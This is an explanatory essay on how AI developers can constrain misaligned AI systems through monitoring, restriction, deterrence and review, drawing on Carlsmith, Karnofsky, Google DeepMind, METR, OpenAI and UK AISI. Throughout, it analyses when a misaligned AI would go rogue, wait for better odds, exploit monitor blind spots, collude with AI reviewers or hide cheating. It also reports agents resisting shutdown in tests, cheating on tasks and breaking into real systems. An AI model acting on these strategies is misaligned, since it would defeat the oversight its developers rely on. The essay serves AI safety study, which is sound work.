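# How Far an AI Developer Can Constrain Misaligned AI Systems

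## What the claim says and where it comes from

Developers train large AI systems rather than writing out their aims. The system attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. After enough rounds the system is good at the tasks, but nobody can say much about how it does them or what it is aiming at. A developer can therefore end up with a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend and would not approve. Work on *alignment* tries to give the system better aims, while *constraint* tries to keep the harm small in case alignment has failed.

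Constraint covers monitoring, restriction and hardening. Monitoring means observing what an AI does, writes or computes to notice trouble and respond. Restriction means withholding access, tools, information, resources or abilities. Hardening means removing weaknesses that an AI could use in computer systems, staff practice or the wider world. These measures guard against *rogue actions*, which are steps an AI takes, against its developer's intent, to gain power, escape control or do serious harm. Rogue actions can happen in a public product or in *internal deployment*, when a company uses an AI internally, often before any release. Every such measure has a *safety cost*, or "safety tax", which is the money, computing power, time and usefulness that a developer gives up for it.

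### Misaligned, scheming, power-seeking

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for systems about as able as the best human professionals, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. One example is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, so misalignment also includes a bias the model has picked up like an instinct, and harm the model makes no attempt to hide. *Scheming* is a much narrower category, in which an AI deliberately hides misaligned aims and appears to cooperate so that it can pursue those aims later.

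An AI can also be misaligned without wanting power. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, emphasized this distinction in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a financial stake in the company. He took the phrase "misaligned and power-seeking" from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI that cared more about fun and less about health than its developer wanted would be misaligned, but it would be far from plotting to take over the world. Karnofsky compares such AIs to people, who have plenty of ugly drives and still do useful work for one another.

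The evidence he had in 2025 fitted the milder description. Models cheated on programming tasks and made the results look like success. Some resisted shutdown in tests, though he thought it unclear what those tests meant. He had not seen a model operating freely in some environment try to set up a copy of itself beyond anyone's reach or move money into its own account. He doubted that models were hiding such attempts, because they were then too unreliable to hide them well. That was a fair inference at the time, but it gets weaker as models become more reliable. He also expected developers to start rewarding AIs for open-ended success, such as making money by any means, which might teach them that gaining power leads to reward.

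Not everyone accepts the distinction. Karnofsky reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, seems to see little gap between an AI with somewhat wrong aims and one that would kill everybody. As Karnofsky reconstructs the view, a powerful AI will ruthlessly optimise the world for something, so any target that isn't exactly right is fatal. Karnofsky says he has tried to understand this view and failed. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument to him, that a system cannot reach human-level intelligence without being power-seeking in some sense. The disagreement matters for constraint because ordinary precautions may get decent work out of an AI with a muddle of odd preferences, as they do with people, but may not work on a system that is looking for gaps in them.

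### What constraint leaves alone

Constraint limits an AI's options, meaning what it could bring about if it tried, without changing its aims. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith divides the methods into those that limit an AI's capabilities and those that change its environment. He then divides the environmental methods into oversight and other ways of hardening the AI's surroundings, from its operating conditions inside a laboratory to the world at large. He sees the central difficulty as the *superhuman strategy*, a plan that people could not have thought of in advance or could not recognise as harmful while it unfolded.

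A developer can also change an AI's incentives without changing its options or its aims. *Deterrence* makes a rogue action unattractive to the AI, whether or not the action remains possible, and *rewarding cooperation* makes good behaviour more attractive by the AI's own standards. The AI need not share the developer's values for either to work, but it must care about something the developer can credibly give or take away.

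Safeguards against misuse resemble constraints on misaligned AI, since both involve monitoring and limits on access, but the adversary is different. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing the AI to do harm, whereas in misalignment the AI itself is the adversary. (They also list honest mistakes by the AI, and the combined effect of many people, organisations and systems, as sources of harm with no such adversary.) A developer who uses a filter to stop customers from extracting dangerous instructions can also rely on the model's training to refuse. The developer can't rely on that training when the model itself may be misaligned, and if a second AI does the checking, the developer has to ask whether that AI is misaligned too. Real cases may involve both misuse and misalignment, for instance if a misaligned AI finds a malicious person to help it.

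### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that a developer can constrain a misaligned AI has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that constraints make rogue actions harder and rarer. The strong form is that constraints alone make it safe to use an AI that may be scheming.

Suppose a firm has doubts about its bookkeeper, so it requires a second signature on large payments and sends in an auditor twice a year. The weak form of the claim is only that these measures make theft harder and probably rarer. A stronger claim is that the firm may knowingly keep a thief in charge of the accounts because these measures will prevent serious losses. To establish that, the firm needs some idea of the most a clever thief could take before anyone noticed, and of whether the money could be recovered.

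The weak form is hard to deny for any one safeguard, but it can still fail on balance if a developer that feels protected gives its AI work it would otherwise have kept back. The strong form needs an argument, and Shah and colleagues describe what one would look like. They call it a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The easiest kind is an inability case, in which the developer argues that the AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried. When that no longer holds, the developer might turn to a supervision case, arguing that it would notice if the AI produced outputs that would cause harm, and would take corrective action that prevents the harm. Noticing does not help if the harm is already done or if nobody acts. The argument must also hold despite the possibility that AI monitors collude with the AI they watch.

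Few of those who take the strong form seriously apply it to every possible AI. Karnofsky applies it to the period when AI is "human-level-ish". If developers can make takeover very hard, or basically impossible, during that period, they can get useful work out of the AI and be better placed for what comes next. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for later. They think they can wait because they expect general capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go in. So the strong claim usually has limits on how capable the system is and how long the arrangement must hold, and the argument is often about those limits.

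### What each side has

A developer has advantages over its AI system that no employer has over its staff. It owns the machines the system runs on, and can inspect everything the system writes and every number inside it. It can copy the system and run the copy through the same situation repeatedly, changing one detail each time. If the system misbehaves, the developer can retrain or replace it. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than human employees, so a developer can restrict their permissions more narrowly, and that monitoring should improve as the AI that does it improves.

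Some commentators have thought this more or less settles the question. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for an online reading group, includes two examples. The reviewer Brian Clegg wanted more thought given to simply cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly saw the problem as one of engineering, and held that if people dislike what an AI decides, they will change its algorithms.

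*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* takes the opposite view, arguing that being able to read and rewrite a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs) does not give anyone control over what the model thinks about. It adds that experiments cannot reveal every problem in advance, because a clever enough AI will not mistake a simulated opportunity for a real one. The point about access is correct as far as it goes. Shah and colleagues concede that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was too undeveloped in 2025 to expose a system that was only pretending to be aligned. But copying, rerunning and replacing a system depend on the developer being able to tell a good result from a bad one, not on understanding the system's insides. Judging results gets harder as the work gets harder.

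The AI's advantages include speed and numbers. Karnofsky estimates that a few months of human-level AI, running fast and in many copies, could amount to thousands or even millions of person-years of work. He is writing about safety research, but the same multiplication applies to work against the developer, so copying can help both the developer and the AI. Numbers help less if the copies do not coordinate, and he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be coordination problems, especially between AIs at different companies.

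Skill also matters. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references to check and nobody to ask. Some applicants mean well, some only want to please, and some are after the money. The child owns the company and can dismiss anyone, but would still struggle to tell which applicants are which.

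The AI's last advantage is that people want what it produces. Karnofsky imagines an AI that writes everyone's code, and people put it in charge of more and more because it does the work well. An AI with no access to anything could do very little harm, but it would also be useless. A developer that tightens the limits gives up some of the value it built the system to provide.

### From boxes to a second line of defence

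The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first well-known classification of these methods in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He separated capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants, and he described four kinds of capability control. *Boxing* reduces the AI's contact with the outside world. *Incentive methods* arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals, for example by having it discount future rewards so steeply that no long-term plot is worth the immediate risk of discovery. *Stunting* limits the AI's faculties or its information. *Tripwires* test the system, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. In present terms, boxing and stunting are restriction, and tripwires are monitoring with an automatic response. His classification has no separate category for hardening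 the wider world.

Bostrom did not expect boxes to last. A useful AI must affect the world somehow, if only through the person who reads its answers, and that person gives it a way out. He had the same doubt about stunting, since a strong reasoner may infer a great deal from very little. He regarded capability control as a temporary help while people solved the problem of the AI's aims. *Superintelligence 13* is more pessimistic. It argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful will sooner or later build one without them, unless the constrained AI is useful enough in the meantime to help people reach a more stable situation.

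Karnofsky built a thought experiment on that "unless" in 2022. An imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy it. If Magma goes ahead, its own systems may act against it. If it holds back, a less careful company may build the technology instead. So Magma tries to make systems that are safe enough to help with alignment research, find security holes, and persuade or equip governments to act. It trains them as well as it can, patches weaknesses they might exploit, has AIs with different abilities and incentives check one another, and avoids ever holding an untrusted system vastly more powerful than the ones it understands. This might be enough if Magma's defences stay ahead of what its AIs could do against them.

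He did not say that it would be. In Cold Takes he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI takeover above 90% or below 10%. He also guesses that AIs without limits will eventually be more powerful than limited ones, so much depends on how long companies are willing to stick with limited ones.

By 2025 a real company had adopted something like Magma's programme as its stated approach. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against misalignment. Training is meant to give the model the right aims, and measures around the model are meant to prevent severe harm if it doesn't. These measures borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has a pass to the building and may be working for someone else. The developer gives the AI only the access its task requires, keeps logs and looks for anomalies. A monitor that takes little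 compute reads everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that takes more. As "defence in depth" behind alignment training, these measures rely only on the weak form of the claim, while the supervision case relies on the strong form.

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues recommended the inability case for current models but warned that it might soon stop applying. In October 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about AI agents that had edited pages on Wikimedia's sites, apparently from May, and about hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service. His best guess was that most of this came from agents being trained for research tasks. His account contains no evidence of scheming, but a developer whose systems can reach other people's servers during training already has to decide what to let them access or change.

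## How constraints change an AI's choice to go rogue

Limits on what an AI can reach make some rogue actions fail. They may also deter the AI from trying, depending on how it chooses. Carlsmith described that choice in February 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In his account, an AI goes rogue if it prefers the best rogue option it can think of to its best option that isn't rogue.

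Whether an AI prefers going rogue to cooperating depends on its *ambition* (how much it values the power it would gain), its *inhibition* (how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power), its *failure aversion* (how much it dislikes trying and failing), and its *satisfaction* with the best it can get by cooperating.

His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million, but she will have to give up her normal life and live abroad under another name. She would also have to lie and steal to get the money. If she fails, the attempt might go unnoticed, or the police might get involved. She weighs all this against keeping her current job and salary.

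A company that wants to keep an employee from stealing can make its payment system harder to hack, but it can also become a better place to work, and it helps if her parents taught her not to steal. Most of what keeps people honest lies somewhere between perfect values and perfect safeguards. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have concentrated too much on those extremes, where either an AI's aims are good enough that it could be trusted with any amount of power or the safeguards would hold against the worst aims imaginable.

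### The break-even chance

Carlsmith puts no numbers on this, and he does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. For an AI that does weigh each outcome by its probability, though, the comparison becomes a short formula. Let S be the value to the AI of succeeding, F the value of trying and failing, and C the value of cooperating, all by the AI's own standards. Let p be the chance of success as the AI sees it. Going rogue is then worth pS + (1 − p)F. That beats C when

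p > (C − F) / (S − F)

as long as the AI prefers success to failure. The right-hand side is the break-even chance. If the AI thinks its odds are better than that, going rogue pays.

| S (success) | F (failure) | C (cooperation) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| 100 | −100 | 20 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 0.2% |

The units are arbitrary, since multiplying all three values by ten, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the break-even chance. An S of 10,000 means that success is worth 500 times as much to this AI as cooperation, when both are measured from failure. It doesn't represent a very intense feeling.

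Suppose a developer withdraws some permissions and adds a monitor, and the AI's chance of successfully going rogue falls from 30% to 5%. An AI that values success (S) at 100 and cooperation (C) at 20 no longer goes rogue, because it needs a 20% chance to make the attempt worthwhile. An AI with the same C but an S of 10,000 still does, because it needs only a 0.2% chance. To deter it, the developer would have to push its chance of success below 0.2% or make cooperation worth more than 500 to it.

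Inhibitions also deter an ambitious AI less than a modest one. If going rogue means lying, and the AI dislikes lying by 30 units whether or not the plan works, then S and F both fall by 30. The modest AI's break-even chance rises from 20% to 50%, but the ambitious AI's only rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. A large enough prize outweighs an inhibition that the AI will trade against other things, but an inhibition that it treats as an absolute rule doesn't fit the formula and may hold. Constraints and inhibitions can also work together. If the developer closes the routes that don't require lying, an AI that dislikes lying is left with only routes it dislikes, even if some of them would work.

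The formula depends on the AI's best rogue option, so counting safeguards can be misleading. Blocking a route with a 30% chance of success achieves little if the next-best route has a 28% chance.

How large S can get depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to the AI. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, imagines an AI that wants paperclips and values twice as many exactly twice as much. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe, it will prefer to cooperate only if cooperating gets it more than half the universe. The paper contrasts this with an AI that gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) from w dollars. Its utility can never exceed 1, and $394 already gives it about 0.98, so it would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of everything. The example shows that an AI can want more resources without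 limit and still have a modest S, though it leaves open whether a developer could train an AI to have such unusual preferences.

When p, the AI's chance of succeeding if it goes rogue, is close to 1, nearly all of these considerations stop mattering. Failure is too unlikely to weigh much, and an AI with many ways to gain power can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. Even a slight preference for success over cooperation is then enough for it to go rogue. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI takeover assumed an AI this likely to succeed, which made the case for expecting rogue behaviour look simpler than it is. An AI whose success is in doubt has more to weigh, and constraints can keep its success in doubt for as long as the developer can cope with superhuman strategies.

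### Prevention, deterrence and correction

A constraint can prevent a rogue action, deter the AI from attempting it, or let the developer notice and correct it. People often use the word "safe" for all three, but they involve different parts of the formula.

Prevention lowers the AI's real chance of success. If an AI cannot reach a server, its attempt to misuse the server fails, whatever it believed or wanted. Deterrence works only through the AI's own view, by lowering its estimate of p or changing how much it values S, F or C. The two usually go together if the AI judges its chances well, which Carlsmith assumed in an earlier version of the framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. If it judges them badly, one can happen without the other. An overconfident AI is not deterred from trying something that prevention has given no chance of working. An AI that wrongly believes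 somebody reads everything it writes may be deterred from an action that nothing would have prevented.

An AI's false belief that it would be detected may not last. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents involved believed that people would scrutinise their transcripts, but they attacked infrastructure within their reach anyway and were not detected. In the model, making the target unreachable prevents the attack however likely the agents think detection is. Deterrence through possible detection weakens unless agents sometimes see real detection, because those that see others go unpunished come to fear it less.

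Correction need not change any term, because it comes after the AI has chosen and acted. The developer notices, stops the AI, repairs the damage and fixes either the weakness or the AI. If the AI expects this, it will count being stopped partway as failure, which lowers its p, and if it dislikes retraining, F falls as well. Correction is useful even against an AI that did not expect it, because the developer learns something before the next attempt.

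The effect of a correction also depends on what the AI learns from it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI in training that can work honestly, cheat openly or conceal its cheating. Once the developer penalises the cheating it detects, the AI learns to work honestly on tasks it can solve. On tasks it cannot solve, it learns to conceal its cheating, unless the developer gives a large enough reward for reporting that the task is impossible. This fits the formula well. The AI can gain from honesty on a solvable task, so a penalty can be enough to make honesty the better option. Honest effort on an unsolvable task earns it nothing, so a penalty for visible cheating mostly gives it a reason to hide the cheating. A developer that sees fewer violations after a fix therefore still has to ask whether the AI is cheating less or hiding it better.

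### The same constraint on three systems

In a hypothetical case, three AIs each manage a company's computing budget and could divert some of it to their own purposes. The developer then tightens its controls, which lowers an attempt's chance of success from 30% to 5%.

An AI that values success at going rogue at 100 (S), failure at 0 (F) and not trying at 20 (C) would divert computing power if it had a 30% chance of success, but not if constraints cut that chance to 5%. Because the constraints deter the AI, the developer sees no incident. The records look the same as they would if the AI were aligned, which may tempt the developer to relax the constraints that deterred it.

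Another is an ambitious calculator, with S at 10,000. If this is the only chance it will get, it tries. The constraint doesn't deter it but still stops 19 attempts out of 20, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice. If the developer doesn't notice and the AI keeps trying, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Prevention that looks adequate for a single attempt therefore only delays the ambitious AI unless the developer detects a failed attempt and corrects the AI.

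The last system acts on impulse, without calculating. It diverts computing power because its job keeps running out of memory and more is within reach. Carlsmith's framework does not really cover this case. He assumes an AI that makes plans, considers rogue ones, and consistently acts on the plans it chooses, though he thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions, at least weakly. An impulsive system has no p to lower, and promises and warnings don't affect it unless training has attached some habit to them. Prevention works on it as well as on any other system. Correction probably works better on it than on either of the systems that calculate, because it doesn't time its actions or hide them.

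Real systems seem to include both kinds. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports tests in which the researchers varied the wording of a rule and what they told the AI about its enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending only on the model. Some models treated the rule as binding. Others weighed it against costs, deadlines and the user's wishes, and a stated penalty could lead them to treat a forbidden action as allowed if they accepted the penalty. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described something similar in 2000, when parents at day-care centres came late more often after a fine for lateness was introduced. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how a model would behave. A developer would have to test its own system to know whether penalties could deter it.

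A system can also reason about consequences and count a penalty as a benefit. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, not as a drawback. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that failure, or the path to success, might attract an AI rather than deter it. For this agent, the sanctions probably raised F. The experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained model would develop such preferences by itself, because the researchers wrote them into the profile. But it is a reason not to assume that an AI dislikes whatever a person would dislike.

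### Waiting, and the deadline

So far each AI has had one decision to make. A patient AI can also cooperate now and go rogue later, when its chances are better.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said the ideal strategy for a misaligned AI that is not yet far beyond human ability is to do nothing wrong at all. He compared this to a headline in the satirical paper The Onion about an al-Qaeda plot to sit back and enjoy the collapse of the United States. The AI's good work would win it responsibility, as in his example of an AI that writes everyone's code, and people would improve its abilities themselves. Anyone worried about its aims would have almost no evidence, except perhaps some suggestive signs in its internal workings.

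Going rogue to gain power makes sense only for an AI that cares what happens later. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with a coding task due in ten minutes. It might do the task better with stolen computing power, but it has no time to steal it. An AI that cares about the next five years has time to steal the computing power and then use it.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the developer will probably replace the model before its moment comes, and the new model may not share its aims. Karnofsky agreed that this might give an AI a deadline. But the deadline has to be tight to make acting now the better choice. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success now and expects a 50% chance in a year, once people trust it. If failure and replacement are equally worthless to it, waiting is better whenever it has more than a 10% chance of still being in use in a year. Anything it gains from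 cooperating in the meantime makes waiting more attractive.

A developer that replaces its models every few months can undermine a misaligned AI's strategy of waiting for better odds. The modest calculator may then never make an attempt, since its odds of success don't reach 20% while it is in service. The ambitious calculator will make its attempt earlier, when it is more likely to fail. Karnofsky wants people to create this kind of time pressure by making progress on alignment, and to recruit AIs to help with that work while monitoring them.

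An AI that expects to be replaced may also expect to lose what it hoped to gain by cooperating. If that lowers C from 20 to 4, the modest calculator's break-even chance drops to 4%, and a 5% chance, which it used to reject, is now worth taking. Quick replacement could then provoke an AI that would have kept cooperating under a slower schedule, unless the developer can offer it something that lasts beyond its replacement.

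Replacement is also less final if an AI's successors might carry on its work. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers scheming AIs too weak to have more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can still hope that a successor will gain power and help it. The successor might happen to share its aims or reward earlier AIs that helped, or the early AI might influence the successor's training. The post finds all of these doubtful. An AI that cares about itself gets nothing from a successor that cares about its own interests, even if they are otherwise alike. The early AI also cannot agree terms with a successor that does not yet exist. And it is unclear why an AI working in secret would succeed in giving its successor the aims it wanted when the developer, with every advantage, failed to do the same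 with that AI. The post also suggests that developers change major elements of training between generations, so that a misaligned AI has less reason to expect the next one to help it.

Karnofsky put more weight on the danger. He thought people should worry most about an early AI's opportunities to interfere with the training of other AIs. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a poor option may still be the best one an AI has. Poor odds don't guarantee good behaviour either. For the ambitious calculator, a 1% chance of success is worth 100, five times what it gets from cooperating.

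### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to the reports on internal deployment that, it argues, laws in California, New York and the European Union now require. It divides the risk into means, motive and opportunity, a scheme taken from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Means* is the AI's ability to cause harm, including covertly. *Motive* is its inclination to do so. *Opportunity* is whatever chance the developer's access controls, permissions and monitoring leave it to do so undetected. The guide recommends that developers give evidence on all three, so that their argument still holds if new findings undermine one of them.

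Means and opportunity together determine the AI's chance of success, while motive covers S, F, C and the inhibitions. The scheme suits a report because each heading calls for its own kind of evidence, such as ability tests for means and security tests for opportunity. But in Carlsmith's framework an AI's inclination to go rogue depends on its chance of success, so motive is not a fixed trait that a developer can measure separately, as the scheme implies. If both calculators have a one in a thousand chance, both will behave perfectly, so their good conduct under tight constraint is very little evidence of what either would do with a chance of one in two. Delaney and colleagues recommend tests that appear to offer the AI an unwatched opportunity, which is one way to raise p without raising the danger. Such a test works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real.

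Of the three kinds of argument, they expect those from lack of means to be the most likely to fail as models improve. Arguments from lack of opportunity are strongest when people regularly attack the safeguards to test them. In the long run, they expect arguments about motive to matter most, because a very capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity to do harm if it chooses. They call relying only on safeguards to contain a powerful misaligned model "a fragile defense".

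The formula gives a reason to agree with them. To deter the ambitious calculator by constraint alone, the developer must keep its chance of success below 0.2% and have evidence that the chance is that low. Even if human testers could imitate the AI perfectly and each attempt were independent, they would need about 1,500 failures in a row to be 95% confident of this, and they would have to start again whenever the AI became more capable. Showing with the same confidence that an AI's chance is below 20% takes only 14 failures in a row. Evidence about an AI's motives, if it showed that the AI's aims were modest, would therefore greatly strengthen the case that its constraints are sufficient.

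METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied the scheme to the most capable AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own although nobody has approved it or knows about it. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to shut them down. The companies gave METR unusual access, including to the models' raw reasoning, but they could withdraw silently and redact details. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

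An AI gains little from a small rogue deployment that the developer can soon shut down. A patient, ambitious AI would probably not start one, so the agents most likely to do so in early 2026 were those with modest aims or no plan at all. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, which would make them more likely to succeed and make success more valuable to the AI.

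## What monitoring can show

Whether a small rogue deployment stays small depends on how soon someone notices it. A developer can look for signs of one in an AI's actions, in what it writes while it works, and in its internal computations.

An AI agent acts by sending commands to other software, such as commands to open a file, run a program, search the web or send a message. These commands leave traces whether or not the AI is honest, and most of the harm an agent could do would be done through them. But their purpose is often unclear. For example, an agent could use the same command to back up a large folder to another machine or to steal its contents.

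Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call the *chain of thought*. This can show why a model ran a command when the command itself does not. In 2026 Anthropic investigated how its Claude models had come to break into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that Claude tended to ignore or explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. A list of commands could hardly have supported that finding, because the finding concerns how the model interpreted its situation. The chain of thought is still limited as evidence, because a model may reach a decision without writing it down. If a developer punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may also learn to write something else.

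A developer can monitor a model's internal activations as well as its text. For example, the developer can collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, train a small detector to tell them apart, and run it whenever the model produces output. The detector works even if the model writes nothing revealing. But it produces only a score, not an explanation of why the score is high, and it may miss kinds of misbehavior that were absent from its training examples.

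OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that combines all three. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text it produces at each step) and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The sequence matters because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless.

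The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses the word *monitorability* for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### How often a bad step gets through

The value of a monitor depends on five things. *Coverage* is the share of the AI's activity that the monitor examines. *Sensitivity* is the share of the bad actions it examines that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. *Delay* is the time between an action and when someone who can intervene learns of it. *Response* is what that person, or an automatic system, then does.

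Suppose a monitor examines 90% of an agent's steps and recognises 80% of the bad ones it examines. It then catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all bad steps and misses 28%. If a plan needs five bad steps, and the monitor's chance of catching each is independent of the others, it would catch at least one in 1 − 0.28⁵, or about 99.8%, of such plans.

Steps in the same plan are rarely independent, however. They may all happen in one test environment, which the monitor may not cover, or all depend on one trick, which it may not recognize. The monitor is then much more likely to miss the whole plan than if the steps were independent.

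| What the five steps have in common | Chance that all five get through |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% |
| The monitor examines all of them or none | 10% |
| The monitor would recognise all of them or none | 20% |
| Both | 28% |

In the last row, five steps are no easier to catch than one. An AI that knew where the monitor was weak could evade it even more often, because it could target those weaknesses instead of relying on chance.

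Coverage also matters more when a plan is short. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* warns that checking only a sample of actions to save money works badly if the AI needs only a few actions. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of all actions and never makes a mistake will still miss a three-action plan 73% of the time, and a fifty-action plan about 0.5% of the time. A developer with a limited budget should therefore check every action where a few could do serious damage, and sample elsewhere.

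The 80% in the example is also hard to establish. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are useful, but they include only those somebody noticed, and a monitor may do better on these than on incidents nobody noticed. Simulated attacks show only whether the monitor catches attacks the testers thought of.

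Auditing real traffic avoids both problems, but bad actions are so rare that the ones a monitor misses are hard to find. If a monitor misses two bad actions a day out of 10 million actions, auditors who carefully re-read 10,000 random actions every day would expect to find one of the misses about every 500 days.

### Ten thousand alarms

When bad actions are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber true ones. A company's agents might take 10 million actions a day, ten of them bad. If its monitor checks every action and flags 80% of the bad ones and one in a thousand of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which eight are true.

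Only about one in 1,250 of these alarms points to a real problem. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs about a hundred full-time reviewers, and each will see a real case roughly once every thirteen working days, which would make it hard to stay alert. A better monitor helps less than one might hope, because it would have to flag fewer than one harmless action in a million for half the alarms to be real.

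A second stage of review helps more. Suppose a more careful reviewer looks at the 10,000 alarms, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones. People then receive about 107 alarms a day, seven of them true, which one person could check in a long day. The whole system now catches 72% of bad actions instead of 80%. That loss is worth accepting if the reviewer can achieve those rates, but the harmless actions it sees will be harder to dismiss than ordinary traffic because they have already been flagged as suspicious.

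OpenAI's October account lists four automated layers before the human response. If the first layer misses a bad action, the later layers can't catch it unless something else draws attention to it.

### Delay and response

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects the problem.

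An hour is short compared with the five days over which the break-in at Hugging Face took place (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but an agent may need only minutes to delete or copy something valuable. Carlsmith points out that an AI could do all its damage in a short burst, so even a monitor that recognised every bad action could do so too late.

The rule to pause when in doubt is sensible, since the people on call will often be unsure. But it works only if few false alarms reach them. A team that had to pause harmless work several times a day would soon be under pressure to dismiss alarms faster.

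A monitor can also block an action until a reviewer has approved it. This removes the delay, but false alarms then interrupt the agents' work. In the example above, the first-stage monitor would block 10,000 harmless actions a day. It therefore makes sense to block actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and to review most others afterwards.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, in ways that went beyond their task. It added real-time monitoring before resuming them, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Reviewing a test afterwards is enough if the agent can affect only the test, but may be too late to prevent harm if the agent has internet access.

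### When AI does the reviewing

Reading 10 million actions a day, at ten seconds each, would take about 3,500 people. Developers have AI do most of this reading instead. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, and hopes its safeguards will then improve along with the models they guard against.

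Carlsmith calls a reviewer *trusted* if the developer can assume that it isn't scheming to undermine the safeguards, whether or not it is good at reviewing. His examples are people and very weak models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A reviewer is *untrusted* if the developer can't assume this, as with another copy of the model under review. The weak models that a developer can most easily trust are also the least likely to understand what a much stronger model is doing.

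A developer can test a reviewer by planting bad actions, but a high score is not enough to show that the reviewer will flag real ones. Suppose one reviewer flags 80% of the planted actions and another flags 99%. If the second is scheming and can tell planted actions from real ones, it may flag the planted ones and let the real ones pass, in which case the first reviewer would be far more useful.

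Planted examples are still worth using, and Carlsmith lists them as a way to prevent collusion. A colluding reviewer that mistakes a real action for a planted one will report it and expose its partner, while one that mistakes a planted action for a real one will let it pass and fail the test. He also suggests having trusted reviewers read the same material, so that any collusion has to be subtle, and limiting how the AIs can communicate. He thinks these measures have some promise for weaker AIs, but that the situation looks bad if the developer must rely on untrusted reviewers to watch a superintelligence.

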